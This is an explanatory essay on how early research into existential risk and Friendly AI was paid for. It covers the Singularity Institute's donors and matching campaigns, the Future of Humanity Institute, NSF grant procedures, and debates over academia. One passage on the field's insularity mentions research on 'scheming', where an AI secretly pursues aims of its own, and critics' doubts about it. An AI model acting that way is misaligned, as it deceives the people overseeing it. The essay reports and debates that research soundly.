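# How early research on existential risk and Friendly AI was funded

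## What the early programmes funded and how a research grant works

Research on existential risk and Friendly AI developed from about 2000, and private donors paid for most of it. Some gave to a nonprofit institute that employed its own researchers. Others paid authors for particular papers, made gifts to universities, or let a panel of experts or a few trusted individuals choose projects. Government agencies, the main source of research money at American universities, contributed less.

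The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term existential risk in 2002. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives his definition: a risk that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide totalitarian state. A war that killed a large part of humanity would not meet the definition if the survivors could recover. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) put nuclear war, nanotechnology and machine intelligence under this heading, although physicists, engineers and computer scientists had until then mostly treated them separately.

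Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction, describes it as AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats this as an engineering problem. It describes the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent AI would need, and argues that the AI's psychology could differ from a human's in ways that depend partly on its designers' decisions.

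Machine ethics is the academic study of how to make machines act ethically, and the term is older than "Friendly AI". According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined it in 1987 in *AI Magazine*, where he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. The field overlaps with Friendly AI but also covers machines of modest ability, while Yudkowsky was writing about minds at least as capable as a human's.

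Around 2000 none of the three had an established funder, journal or university department, as the places where the founding texts appeared suggest. Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when his paper came out in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, whose publisher is a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The institute Yudkowsky had helped to found published his book-length text. Researchers in machine ethics first marked out their field at a symposium in the autumn of 2005. An application to a government agency might still have succeeded, but the applicant would have had trouble finding a programme to send it to, or reviewers who had worked on the subject. As late as 2013 Bostrom wrote that questions about human extinction "remain poorly understood".

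### The main funders and recipients

Until about 2012 the field was small and close to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. The *Timeline of AI safety* names the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders in those years. Larger organisations came later, including Open Philanthropy, which in 2019 committed $55 million over five years to a single new research centre.

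| Year | Event | Role in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 | Recipient |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University; it closes in 2024 | Recipient |
| 2014 | Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others found the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit | Takes donations and makes grants |
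| 2016 | Open Philanthropy, which grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, makes AI safety a focus area; it becomes Coefficient Giving in 2025 | Funder |
| 2019 | The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes over the granting of Tallinn's money from another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Funder |

### The steps of a government grant

Most academic scientists are used to a different arrangement, the project grant. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research in most fields outside medicine, is a good example because it publishes its procedures in detail. In the early 2020s, those procedures worked as follows.

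NSF's grant process begins with a call for proposals, which is either a broad description of a research area or a solicitation. Scientists can often respond to a broad description at any time, while a solicitation is narrower, usually runs for a limited period and puts proposals in direct competition. NSF says applicants have at least 90 days to prepare. Some solicitations ask for a short preliminary proposal, partly so that people with very little chance of success don't have to write a full one.

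A scientist, called the principal investigator, writes the proposal, but the scientist's employer submits it. *Chapter I* of NSF's proposal guide, which covers eligibility, allows applications from American universities and colleges, and from American nonprofits directly associated with research or education, such as independent laboratories and museums. People without an affiliation may not apply, because recipients of federal money must show that they can meet federal accounting and audit rules. NSF also rarely funds foreign organisations directly. Rules like these would have excluded a lone author writing about existential risk, and in most cases an Oxford institute too. The Singularity Institute, as an American nonprofit, was the kind of organisation that could apply, at least on paper.

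At NSF a programme officer, usually a scientist or engineer in the field, first checks that the proposal is complete and then looks for reviewers. NSF's *Chapter III* says that three to ten people from outside the agency usually review a proposal. Applicants may suggest reviewers and list people they would rather not have. Some reviewers write their assessments alone, while others sit on a panel that discusses a batch of proposals and writes a summary of its view on each. All reviewers judge a proposal on its intellectual merit, which is its potential to advance knowledge, and its broader impacts, which are its potential to benefit society. For both criteria, they consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, how well qualified the team is, and whether it has the resources it needs.

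The reviewers advise the programme officer, who decides what to recommend after considering their comments and the full set of projects the programme supports. An officer may want several approaches to the same question, a risky project that could change a field, or more capacity in a new area. A proposal can therefore be funded without top marks from every reviewer, and NSF warns that "excellent" ratings from all of them do not guarantee funding. The division director, who is the officer's superior, normally gives final scientific approval. A grants officer then examines the budget and the applicant's finances, and only this official can commit the government's money. NSF aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months, and the financial stage generally takes up to 30 days more. All applicants receive the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, and they may resubmit a rejected proposal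 after substantial revision.

Principal investigators submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award they receive. NSF's *Proposal & Award Policies & Procedures Guide (PAPPG)* forecast more than 46,500 proposals and 12,900 awards for fiscal year 2024, a success rate of more than one in four. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*, from 2026, gives lower figures of more than 43,000 proposals and about 8,300 awards a year, or fewer than one in five. NSF estimates that each proposal takes 120 hours to prepare, so on the 2026 figures applicants together spend roughly 620 hours on proposals for every award.

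A grant to a university covers both direct and indirect costs. Direct costs, such as salaries and equipment, belong to one project. Indirect costs, or overhead, pay for buildings, utilities and administration that many projects share. The government negotiates a rate with each large institution, and The Scientist's *Indirect Cost Caps* reports rates of 60 to 70 per cent at the top research universities. The rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant. If a project has $100,000 of direct costs, all subject to a 60 per cent rate, the university receives another $60,000, and overhead makes up 37.5 per cent of the $160,000 total. The share is lower across NSF as a whole, presumably because many awards went to organisations with lower rates or to activities with little overhead. *Actions Needed to Improve Oversight of Indirect Costs for Research* (2017), by the US Congress's auditors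 at GAO, puts it at 16 to 24 per cent of annual award funding between 2000 and 2016.

In May 2025 NSF tried to limit universities to a standard rate of 15 per cent for indirect costs. A federal court struck down the policy, Congress then prohibited it, and NSF's *Policy Notice* (2026) removed what remained of it from grant terms on 1 September 2026.

Once the work is under way, the investigator must submit a report every year, due in the 90 days before the budget period ends, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *NSF Project Reporting and Monitoring Guidelines* (2023). Within 120 days of the project's end, the investigator must also submit a final report and an account of the outcomes written for the general public.

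NSF has since loosened the review stage. In a staff memorandum of December 2025, NSF (2025) cut the minimum from three reviews to two and let a member of staff write one of them in rare cases when outside reviewers could not be found in time. It also let programme officers recommend an award without a panel discussion. NSF attributed the changes to a smaller workforce and a backlog after a 43-day government shutdown. A larger change may still come from the White House budget office, which proposed in May 2026 that political appointees should approve grants across the federal government. NSF had planned to align its own rules with that proposal but dropped the plan in November, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026). The older procedure, with three or more reviews, is the right comparison for the years from 2000 to 2019.

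### Kinds of funding

An NSF award is an earmarked grant, which means the recipient may spend the money only on a named project. If the budget is cut by a tenth or more in discussions with the programme officer, NSF requires the applicant to shrink the project to match.

General support is money that the recipient may spend as it sees fit. The donor has to judge the organisation and its people, since there may be no plan to assess and the organisation can change direction without asking permission. Much of the giving to institutes in this field was general support.

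In commissioned work, the funder decides what it wants, such as a paper on a particular question, and pays someone to produce it. The funder needs to know in advance which question is worth asking, whereas with a project grant the idea usually comes from the researcher.

Unlike a grant, a prize pays for research after it is done. Researchers work at their own expense and the funder pays for the results it judges best, so those who fail bear the cost. The AI Alignment Prize, which began at the end of 2017, brought this method to AI safety. Fellowships support a person, often a student or early-career researcher, for a fixed time and with some freedom over the topic. Open Philanthropy introduced annual AI fellowships in 2018. Even NSF relaxes its affiliation rule for postdoctoral fellowships, allowing individuals to apply.

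These kinds of funding overlap. For example, "milestone-based funding" is part grant and part prize, because payment depends on progress towards technical objectives that the funding agency sets beforehand. Stone (2026), then performing the duties of NSF's director, announced more use of it in the letter *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*.

### Five questions for any programme

Labels such as "grant" or "donation" leave out most of what matters about a funding decision. Asking five questions reveals it, whether the funder is a private donor or a government agency.

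1. Who may apply? A funder can publish an open call, invite a few people it already knows, or take no applications and go looking for projects itself. Formal eligibility is only part of the answer, because an open call reaches only those who hear of it.

2. Who judges? It may be outside experts, the funder's staff, or the donor in person. In a field with few researchers, the people best able to assess a proposal are likely to know the applicant, or to be applying for the same money.

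3. How does the funder combine the judgements? Averaging scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A panel that seeks consensus may do the same, while a single decision-maker can back an idea that divides the experts. NSF itself now plans to experiment on this point: Stone describes "Golden Tickets", with which one reviewer could champion a proposal that might not survive a panel's consensus.

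4. What terms bind the money? These include its purpose, how long it lasts, how much the host institution may take in overhead, and whether the funder pays in advance. American universities mostly spend first and then claim the money back from the government, which a small institute without reserves would find hard to do.

5. Who checks the result? At NSF the investigator writes the reports on the investigator's own project. A private donor may ask for less than that, or may hire outside experts to read what the money produced.

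## Why funders paid for research outside universities

The Singularity Institute relied on private donations and worked outside any university. The Future of Humanity Institute also relied mostly on private donations, but it was part of Oxford. So a reason to prefer donors to government agencies is not always a reason to leave the university, though people who defended these institutes around 2010 often treated the two as the same. Their main arguments were that working on the topic harms an academic career, that journals are slow and resist new ideas, that donations achieve more in a neglected field, and that few academics can judge the work.

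### Careers and grant fashions

A common complaint about universities was that they leave little time for research. In December 2010 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality, wrote in *Best career models for doing research?* that young academics spend years on someone else's ideas. Once they lead their own group, they spend most of their time on grant applications and administration, and in Finland professors also have to teach. The writer thought a freelance journalist there could earn enough in one week a month to do research for the other three.

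Supporters of the two institutes added that existential risk was a bad subject for a career. Philosophers respected Bostrom's work on anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist, but superintelligence was a poor choice of topic for anyone on a normal philosophy track. Economists gave Robin Hanson little credit for his papers on the economics of machine intelligence, and he had spent many years on more standard topics to get tenure. Even in machine ethics, military drones were a safer career choice than human extinction. On this view, researchers needed either tenure or a donor to work on existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute's experience seemed to support this. When private gifts fell short, its staff had to apply for academic grants and then do some work they thought less important.

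Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found traces of the same penalty fifteen years later. In 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about the prospect of AI automating AI research. A doctoral student said that an academic who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A scientist at an AI company had the impression, as an outsider, that people in universities could not discuss it for fear of losing funding, but did not report a lost grant. The sample is also small and far from random, since 182 people received invitations and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and referrals.

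The penalty had probably shrunk by then for AI safety in general. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. David Krueger, one of the three interviewers, says most academics dismissed it as fringe until quite recently.

Tenure gives researchers some of the freedom that donors were offering. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* describes an analysis of more than 12,000 professors, who after tenure tended to publish fewer "hit" articles and more novel work, much of it riskier. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion said tenure comes 10 to 15 years after the start of graduate school, a long wait for someone who thinks the problem is urgent.

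The same commenter still favoured a top university, and thought that people who hoped to work alone badly underestimated how much others had already done and how much they would gain from able colleagues. A postdoctoral researcher who was about to quit because of growing demands for grant applications and management also recommended doing a doctorate first. It could pay for four years of research with little supervision, and afterwards a friendly professor might arrange an unpaid post with library access and perhaps a desk. Someone else in the thread jokingly proposed the "Bostrom Solution", which was to be so brilliant that a rich person pays for your own institute at Oxford. That would fully meet the career argument, which calls for money with few conditions but doesn't require the researcher to leave the university.

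### The Singularity Institute and the journals

The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had a narrower disagreement with academia, over whether its staff should write for journals. In March 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, who had left a job in IT to write about Friendly AI, thought they should. In *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (2011), he pointed out that after ten years the institute had no papers in established peer-reviewed journals. He estimated that he had read about 80 per cent of the machine ethics literature, and he thought it had not caught up with Yudkowsky's thinking in 2001. But academics could hardly learn from work that nobody had written up in academic terms. He thought journal papers would also impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult, save its staff from answering the same questions repeatedly, and attract criticism, some of it useful.

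Muehlhauser's main example was *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 essay in which Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a person choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The person wants the diamond and wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so they choose box A, but Yudkowsky says their "volition" is for box B. Philosophers already had a large literature on this idea, under names such as "informed desire", and Muehlhauser saw no need for a new word. He also found that Yudkowsky had used "extrapolation" for two different things. Telling the person where the diamond is changes only the means, because they wanted the diamond all along, whereas growing into a better person may change what they want as an end. A referee who knew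 the literature might well have asked Yudkowsky to separate the two, and the answer would affect what the AI ought to do.

A few weeks later, Muehlhauser gave the opposing case in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (2011). He wrote that work on websites, including Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to get more attention than similar work in journals. He also argued that journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise, and that editors and reviewers were biased and disliked novelty. Researchers have since tried to measure such bias in peer review. He added that it was easier to influence established academics than to become one.

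By December Muehlhauser was the institute's executive director, and a member of the LessWrong forum asked him about the institute's lack of rigour. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), he answered that this had once been his largest concern. He now stressed the delay before publication, which he put at four months to two years. He also said that authors often do most of their work after a journal has accepted the article, when the main ideas are already on paper. Academics who want tenure have to put up with this, but the institute's researchers did not want tenure.

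Muehlhauser took the Polymath Project as his model of fast research. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog and invited anyone to help. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 comments, and Gowers announced he was confident they had solved a harder problem that included the original. Muehlhauser said the institute's work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, had gone much the same way, through blog posts, a workshop and a mailing list.

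The comparison is only partly apt. Mathematicians can check a proof wherever it appears, whereas much of the writing on Friendly AI was informal argument. Gowers also had a chair at Cambridge, so Polymath was a case of academics using the web without leaving the university. Muehlhauser estimated that the institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written". Until somebody wrote them, outsiders would have had to piece the ideas together from blog posts, emails and conversations with staff.

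Readers of the April post raised other objections. One said that the usual demand to "revise and resubmit" improves papers, and that referees stop authors from misrepresenting rival views or claiming too much. This matters most to readers outside the specialism, who can't easily check. Another looked up Yudkowsky's citations on Google Scholar and found that two chapters in an academic volume edited by Bostrom had already been cited more than a much older online tutorial. This was limited evidence, but the claim that web publication had more influence rested mostly on impressions.

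Both sides cited Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, in preprints that he posted online in 2002 and 2003 and did not write for a journal. But he was already a respected mathematician, and one commenter wondered whether anybody would have noticed the same files from an unknown person. The prize for the proof could be awarded only after a peer-reviewed version had stood unchallenged for some years.

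The institute's choice hurt its credibility. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff about whether donors should support it. Karnofsky (2011) accepted many of its controversial premises, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk. But he saw few "impressive" achievements, such as patents, publications or commercial products, and doubted that its philosophy publications were relevant. He could not tell whether the institute had the right team. The staff called this fair and said they were pushing to publish in traditional journals, though the institute later complained that the interview had represented its positions badly.

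The institute also worried about patents and products because knowledge useful for building advanced AI could help somebody build a dangerous one. Muehlhauser compared a textbook with such instructions to a published recipe for a lethal virus. Karnofsky was sceptical and suggested harmless applications, such as speech recognition and translation. If the institute was right to be careful, outsiders had even less to judge it by, since they could not tell whether a team that published little was keeping its best results secret or had none.

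By June 2012 Muehlhauser no longer agreed with either of his posts. He now said that most research on Friendly AI happened in conversation and on mailing lists, as it does in any new area. Papers were useful, he thought, because they forced their writers to be clear and reached busy people who use peer review to decide what to read. If a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that did not improve a paper, the institute would take the paper elsewhere. A junior academic could not have done this so easily, so the dispute had some bearing on where people should work. Journal demands were no obstacle for Bostrom, who had private funding at Oxford and posted his preprints on his website.

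### Neglect and counterfactual impact

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This impact may be small in a crowded field, because if one funder turns down a good project, another will probably fund it. When few funders support a subject, a project that one of them turns down may never happen.

Louie Helm, the Singularity Institute's director of development, made a version of this argument to donors in the winter of 2011. University presses had just published books on machine ethics and robot ethics, and the US military had paid for research on lethal robots. Helm wrote that all of this work dealt with limited kinds of AI and missed the most important concern, how to ensure that smarter-than-human AI benefits humanity. The institute had worked on that problem longer than anyone else.

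A donation to a neglected field is valuable only if the recipient can use it. When Karnofsky asked in February 2011 whether the institute could do more with substantially more money, the staff said they had no immediate plans for it, although a project to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. By December, Muehlhauser had a fuller answer. With $100 million, the institute would argue its case in person to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and hire those it convinced. Karnofsky also rejected the argument, nicknamed "Pascal's mugging", that a vast possible benefit can make up for a tiny chance of success, and the staff agreed with him.

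Friendly AI research looked more neglected if one counted only the handful of people who used that name for their work, since others might have been producing results that would help. In the 2010 discussion, the advocate of top universities had the impression that most people on LessWrong were unaware of the last 20 years of progress in statistical machine learning and cognitive science. If so, they would have had difficulty judging what academics had left undone.

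Gifts to universities can also have a large counterfactual impact, or none if the professors would have done the same work anyway. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post from about 2022, expected no impact if a donor endowed a chair in the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. The commenter expected the university to take the money and its staff to carry on as before, with "AGI safety" added to press releases and CVs. The commenter gave no example, but a milder version of this happened at the Future of Humanity Institute, where some hires did almost no work on existential risk because it is hard to move academics off the agenda they arrive with. The commenter did not object to funding a particular project under a particular professor, which a donor can compare with projects elsewhere. An earmarked grant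 might therefore solve the problem while keeping the work in the university.

The argument that the field is neglected also weakens as funding grows. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into its programme on advanced AI since January 2024. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the shortage is now in research with human participants. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands, yet past grant programmes have mainly funded technical work.

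### Who could judge the work

NSF-style review needs independent experts, and Friendly AI had few. In July 2010, a reader commented on GiveWell's blog (2010) that the subject did not suit the charity evaluator's standard methods and that just defining the right questions would be a huge step forward. Karnofsky agreed and said that GiveWell hoped to do more kinds of work.

Karnofsky then tried to rely on the opinions of people who knew more than he did. In the February 2011 interview he told the institute that famous experts mostly ignored its arguments, and that the best-placed people he knew personally mostly disagreed with them. The staff replied by naming two donors, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one. His search is some evidence that the institute's arguments could withstand informed conversation,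 but little evidence that its staff could do the research, and a donor who trusts Tallinn's judgement still needs to know how good that judgement is. Endorsements from the institute's wider circle would have persuaded Karnofsky less, since he later recalled having had "a generally skeptical view" of the community that introduced him to it (Karnofsky 2016).

Karnofsky suggested a more practical test, which was for the institute's people to achieve something impressive that outsiders could recognise. If they had rare insight and ability, they should be able to do this, and trying would keep them from relying only on their own intuitions. But it would take time away from the research that donors were paying for.

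How to identify good researchers was still being debated in about 2022. One participant thought the best judges were people already doing work that the AI safety community valued, and that their interviews and work tests did an okay job of spotting talent. But there were few such people, and they were very busy. This approach is also circular, because a community with mistaken ideas about good research will pick judges who share the mistake. The participant partly conceded this, but thought academics would be even more confused because they had less experience of the problem. The post's writer doubted that the community had any method for spotting good researchers and thought academia could sometimes help.

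A donor who has found competent judges can ask them about a project just as easily whether the applicant works at Oxford or at an independent institute.

### Reasons to leave the university itself

Universities rarely give research posts to people without the usual qualifications, while Muehlhauser told potential recruits that the Singularity Institute did not require a doctorate. He himself was running the institute nine months after his first contact with it. A donation to a university would have been little use to a researcher like Yudkowsky, who had no academic career.

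Cost has since become another reason. Transformer reports that training a leading AI model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, which no computer science department could match. Most safety research needs far less, but some needs access to the models. Many researchers believe they can get it only by joining a company, although Krueger says access varies a good deal inside companies too.

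A company may also give researchers less freedom than a university. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who reviewed papers closely before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected a refusal might not start the project. The career argument was originally about the freedom to choose one's subject, which this kind of work does not provide.

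*The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that the field should return to academia. It said independent institutes had made sense when academia was not ready for the subject, but the field now needed researchers with real expertise, supervisors for its students, and papers that forced people to solve concrete problems. It added that the public relied on academia to tell knowledge from quackery. Critics replied that the need to publish would push academics towards small problems they could finish quickly. One thought academia might take 100 years to solve the alignment problem (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend), when the world had ten.

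They also argued about track records. A sceptic of academia said that most progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts do, had come from Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic. The post's writer answered that the methods SHAP and LIME, two of the most important advances in interpretability more broadly, had come from universities. The writer and the main critic eventually agreed that the choice should depend on the person and the project. That seems right, so donors have no general reason to avoid universities.

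### The insularity criticism

The field outside universities has since acquired its own fellowships, forums and funders, so a young researcher can now train, find money and publish without leaving it. Transformer argues that this has made the field insular. Many of the people involved live in the Bay Area or London, share friends and sometimes partners, and depend on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. Transformer says that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest such donor it discusses, so it had little to gain from making this criticism.

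Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, told colleagues that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability kept reinventing existing methods because they ignored academic journals and conferences. Muehlhauser had found much the same problem in Yudkowsky's essay on volition. More seriously, a group of researchers quoted by Transformer compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues aims of its own, with research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. They said most papers that reported scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected powerful AI soon.

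Several academic works describe the same separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics as research silos and traces much of AI safety's direction to effective altruism. *Studying People to Study AI* finds that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers well but reproduce the field's narrow choice of methods. Critics within existential risk studies also report difficulty. *Democratising Risk*, a post about their paper criticising the field, says the paper went through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, half of them chosen as likely sceptics, and still faced an "unbelievably high" burden of proof. This is the critics' own account, so it is hard to know how much of the difficulty came from bias and how much from ordinary disagreement.

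Researchers' main defence of their closeness is that it lets them work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Working with people they already know is also quicker than vetting strangers. Peer review in computer science also has problems, such as some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT.

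Speed is a weaker reason for avoiding universities than it was in 2011, because machine learning researchers there now post preprints too. It may not be the real reason either. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside academia usually gave him for not publishing in the normal venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

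An independent institute could get outside scrutiny in other ways. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the field relied heavily on trust and reputation and risked becoming an intellectual monoculture. The paper proposes requiring researchers to publish their data and other materials and to disclose the results of attempts to break their own work, so that outsiders can check and challenge it. A donor could attach both requirements to a grant, whether or not the recipient is a university.

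## Donations to the Singularity Institute and payments for named papers

Donors to the Singularity Institute rarely attached conditions to their gifts, so the institute's leaders usually decided how to spend the money. The main exceptions came between 2009 and 2012, when the institute let donors choose papers to pay for from a list and later commissioned an article from an academic philosopher.

### Founders and early donors

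According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute began accepting donations in April 2001, after receiving tax-exempt status. Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began by designing a programming language called Flare for this purpose, but abandoned it in 2003.

American charities file a yearly public tax return, Form 990. In 2011 a member of LessWrong who was thinking of donating went through the institute's returns for 2002 to 2009 and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). At the end of 2004 the institute had only about $32,450. A year later it had either $165,284 or $95,105, depending on the return. The member thought the institute had left some expenses out of the earlier return, and that no money was missing.

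In those years Yudkowsky was the main recipient of the institute's grants for AI research. According to the returns, no public funds went into the grants, because he was also an officer. This suggests that the founders or people close to them paid for his work. From 2006 he and the other officers received salaries instead.

The institute's finances changed when Peter Thiel became a donor. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he led a campaign that matched other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisers shortly before the campaign ended. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These gifts totaled $323,000, most of the public support the institute received that year. The LessWrong member had expected to find a broad base of small donations from futurism enthusiasts, and admitted being badly wrong.

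The Singularity Institute also raised money through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology that it started in 2006. The conference was free at first. The 2007 event cost $101,577, and the institute began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors in 2008. By 2010 the conference made a surplus. Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought it in December 2012. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute told supporters that it would put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

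### Who controlled general support

The leaders who decided how to spend general donations changed over time. Tyler Emerson was executive director from 2004 until early 2009. Michael Vassar was then president until 2012, and Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011. Large donors could presumably influence them in conversation, as Thiel could through his advisory post, but a person who sent $100 had little information beyond the tax returns and the institute's own announcements.

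The returns showed that total pay for officers jumped in 2006 and then fell for several years, even as donations grew. They also listed Yudkowsky's 2009 pay as $95,000. He said this was too high because the payroll company had included his first month of 2010, which would put his pay at about $88,000 a year. But the institute grouped much of its other spending under broad headings, and the returns could not show whether the research was any good. The LessWrong member asked the institute to itemise its programme costs and to tell supporters more often what its researchers were working on.

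The member also recommended larger savings, since the institute did not have enough to last a year without donations. Despite these reservations, they found the use of funds "highly efficient" and decided to donate more than originally planned.

In November 2009 Amy Willey Labenz, who had joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in September, discovered that a former contractor had been embezzling money. The institute reported a theft of $118,803, more than the total matching funds offered in Thiel's campaign. It took legal action and eventually recovered part of the money. Willey Labenz became chief compliance officer within about a month and chief operating officer the following April.

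An intern found the theft, which suggests that nobody more senior had been checking the accounts closely. Karnofsky criticised the institute's competence in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), and Muehlhauser generally accepted the complaints about its past.

### Matching campaigns

Much of the institute's public fundraising took place around the turn of the year, in campaigns with a deadline and a matching fund.

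| Campaign | Matching fund | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Led by Peter Thiel |
| December 2009 to February 2010 | $100,000 | Edwin Evans, Rolf Nelson, Henrik Jonsson, Jason Joachim and Robert Lecnik |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | $115,000 | Several major donors |

The sponsors promised to match other people's donations dollar for dollar, up to the limit. The institute told donors that this would double their impact, which is true only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money or spent it on something less useful. Some of the sponsors were already committed to the institute and might well have given the same amount without a match. Evans backed two campaigns, and Nelson and Jonsson had both co-written papers with the institute's researchers in 2009.

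One small donor offered $500 on condition that somebody else matched it. Another supporter pointed out that anyone who valued the institute's work would rather give $500 than nothing, whatever other people did, so the threat to withhold the money was probably a bluff. A third person still gave an extra $1,000 in response to the offer, and the first donor then paid the $500.

Tallinn, who lived in Estonia, said he was willing to support an organisation ten time zones away because he had found none on his side of the world that took the risk from machine intelligence as seriously. At least four of the institute's other major donors in 2013 said they had first encountered it through a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had been publishing.

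### Letting donors choose: the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge

The 2010 Singularity Research Challenge, which opened in December 2009, differed from the other campaigns because donors could choose what to fund. The institute published a list of proposals with a budget for each, and many were for academic papers. Discover's *Singularity Institute Research Challenge* quotes the institute as saying it had put more details of its current and possible work online than ever before, so that people could easily fund the proposals they liked best.

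According to the institute's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), a donor could name a proposal when making a gift, and the money then counted towards that proposal's budget. Once a proposal was fully funded, the institute moved it to a file of "active projects" and publicly committed to the work. Donors who did not want to choose could give to the general fund.

*SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), a blog post by a utilitarian donor concerned with reducing suffering, copied out the budget for one of the papers. It dealt with anthropic reasoning and cost $5,960. The institute had worked this out as follows:

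- A typical conference paper took 1.25 months of one person's time. This one had to bring together many different topics, so the institute multiplied the figure by 1.5 and rounded the result to 1.9 months.
- A month of a skilled full-time researcher cost $2,400, which made $4,560 for the paper.
- Conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400.

These prices were very low. The monthly rate comes to $28,800 a year, while the Future of Humanity Institute estimated at about the same time that a postdoctoral researcher cost it $200,000 for two years, including travel and a share of overhead. The Singularity Institute could charge less partly because some of the people who worked on its papers were unpaid visitors given room and board.

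Donors who gave at least $1,000 could also contact Anna Salamon, one of the institute's researchers, to discuss a new project. The blogger suggested a study of which computations people would count as suffering. In a later comment, the blogger mentioned paying for a series of papers on what advanced AI would mean for the suffering of wild animals. The topic had changed slightly in negotiation so that it would also interest people who cared less about wild animals.

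Donors filled the role that reviewers have in a conventional grant programme. Their influence was proportional to the amount they gave, and they did not have to show any knowledge of the subject. The institute still had a good deal of control, because it wrote the list of projects, set the prices and chose who would do the work. It also said that some of the projects would go ahead without earmarked donations. A gift towards one of those would have changed little, since it freed the same amount of general money for something else.

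### What donors chose

Most donors did not choose a specific item from the list. When the campaign reached its goal of $100,000 at the end of February 2010, $78,455 had gone to the general fund and $21,545, a little over a fifth, to the items on the list.

One donor gave $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", the idea that an AI could improve very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, hoping the paper would make more AI researchers take the possibility seriously. Another donor with $500 to give considered funding a paper estimating how many lives each dollar spent on Friendly AI might save, but decided that the institute was a better judge of where to put the money. Donors who reasonably take this view may value a list of projects more as a sign of openness than as a set of options.

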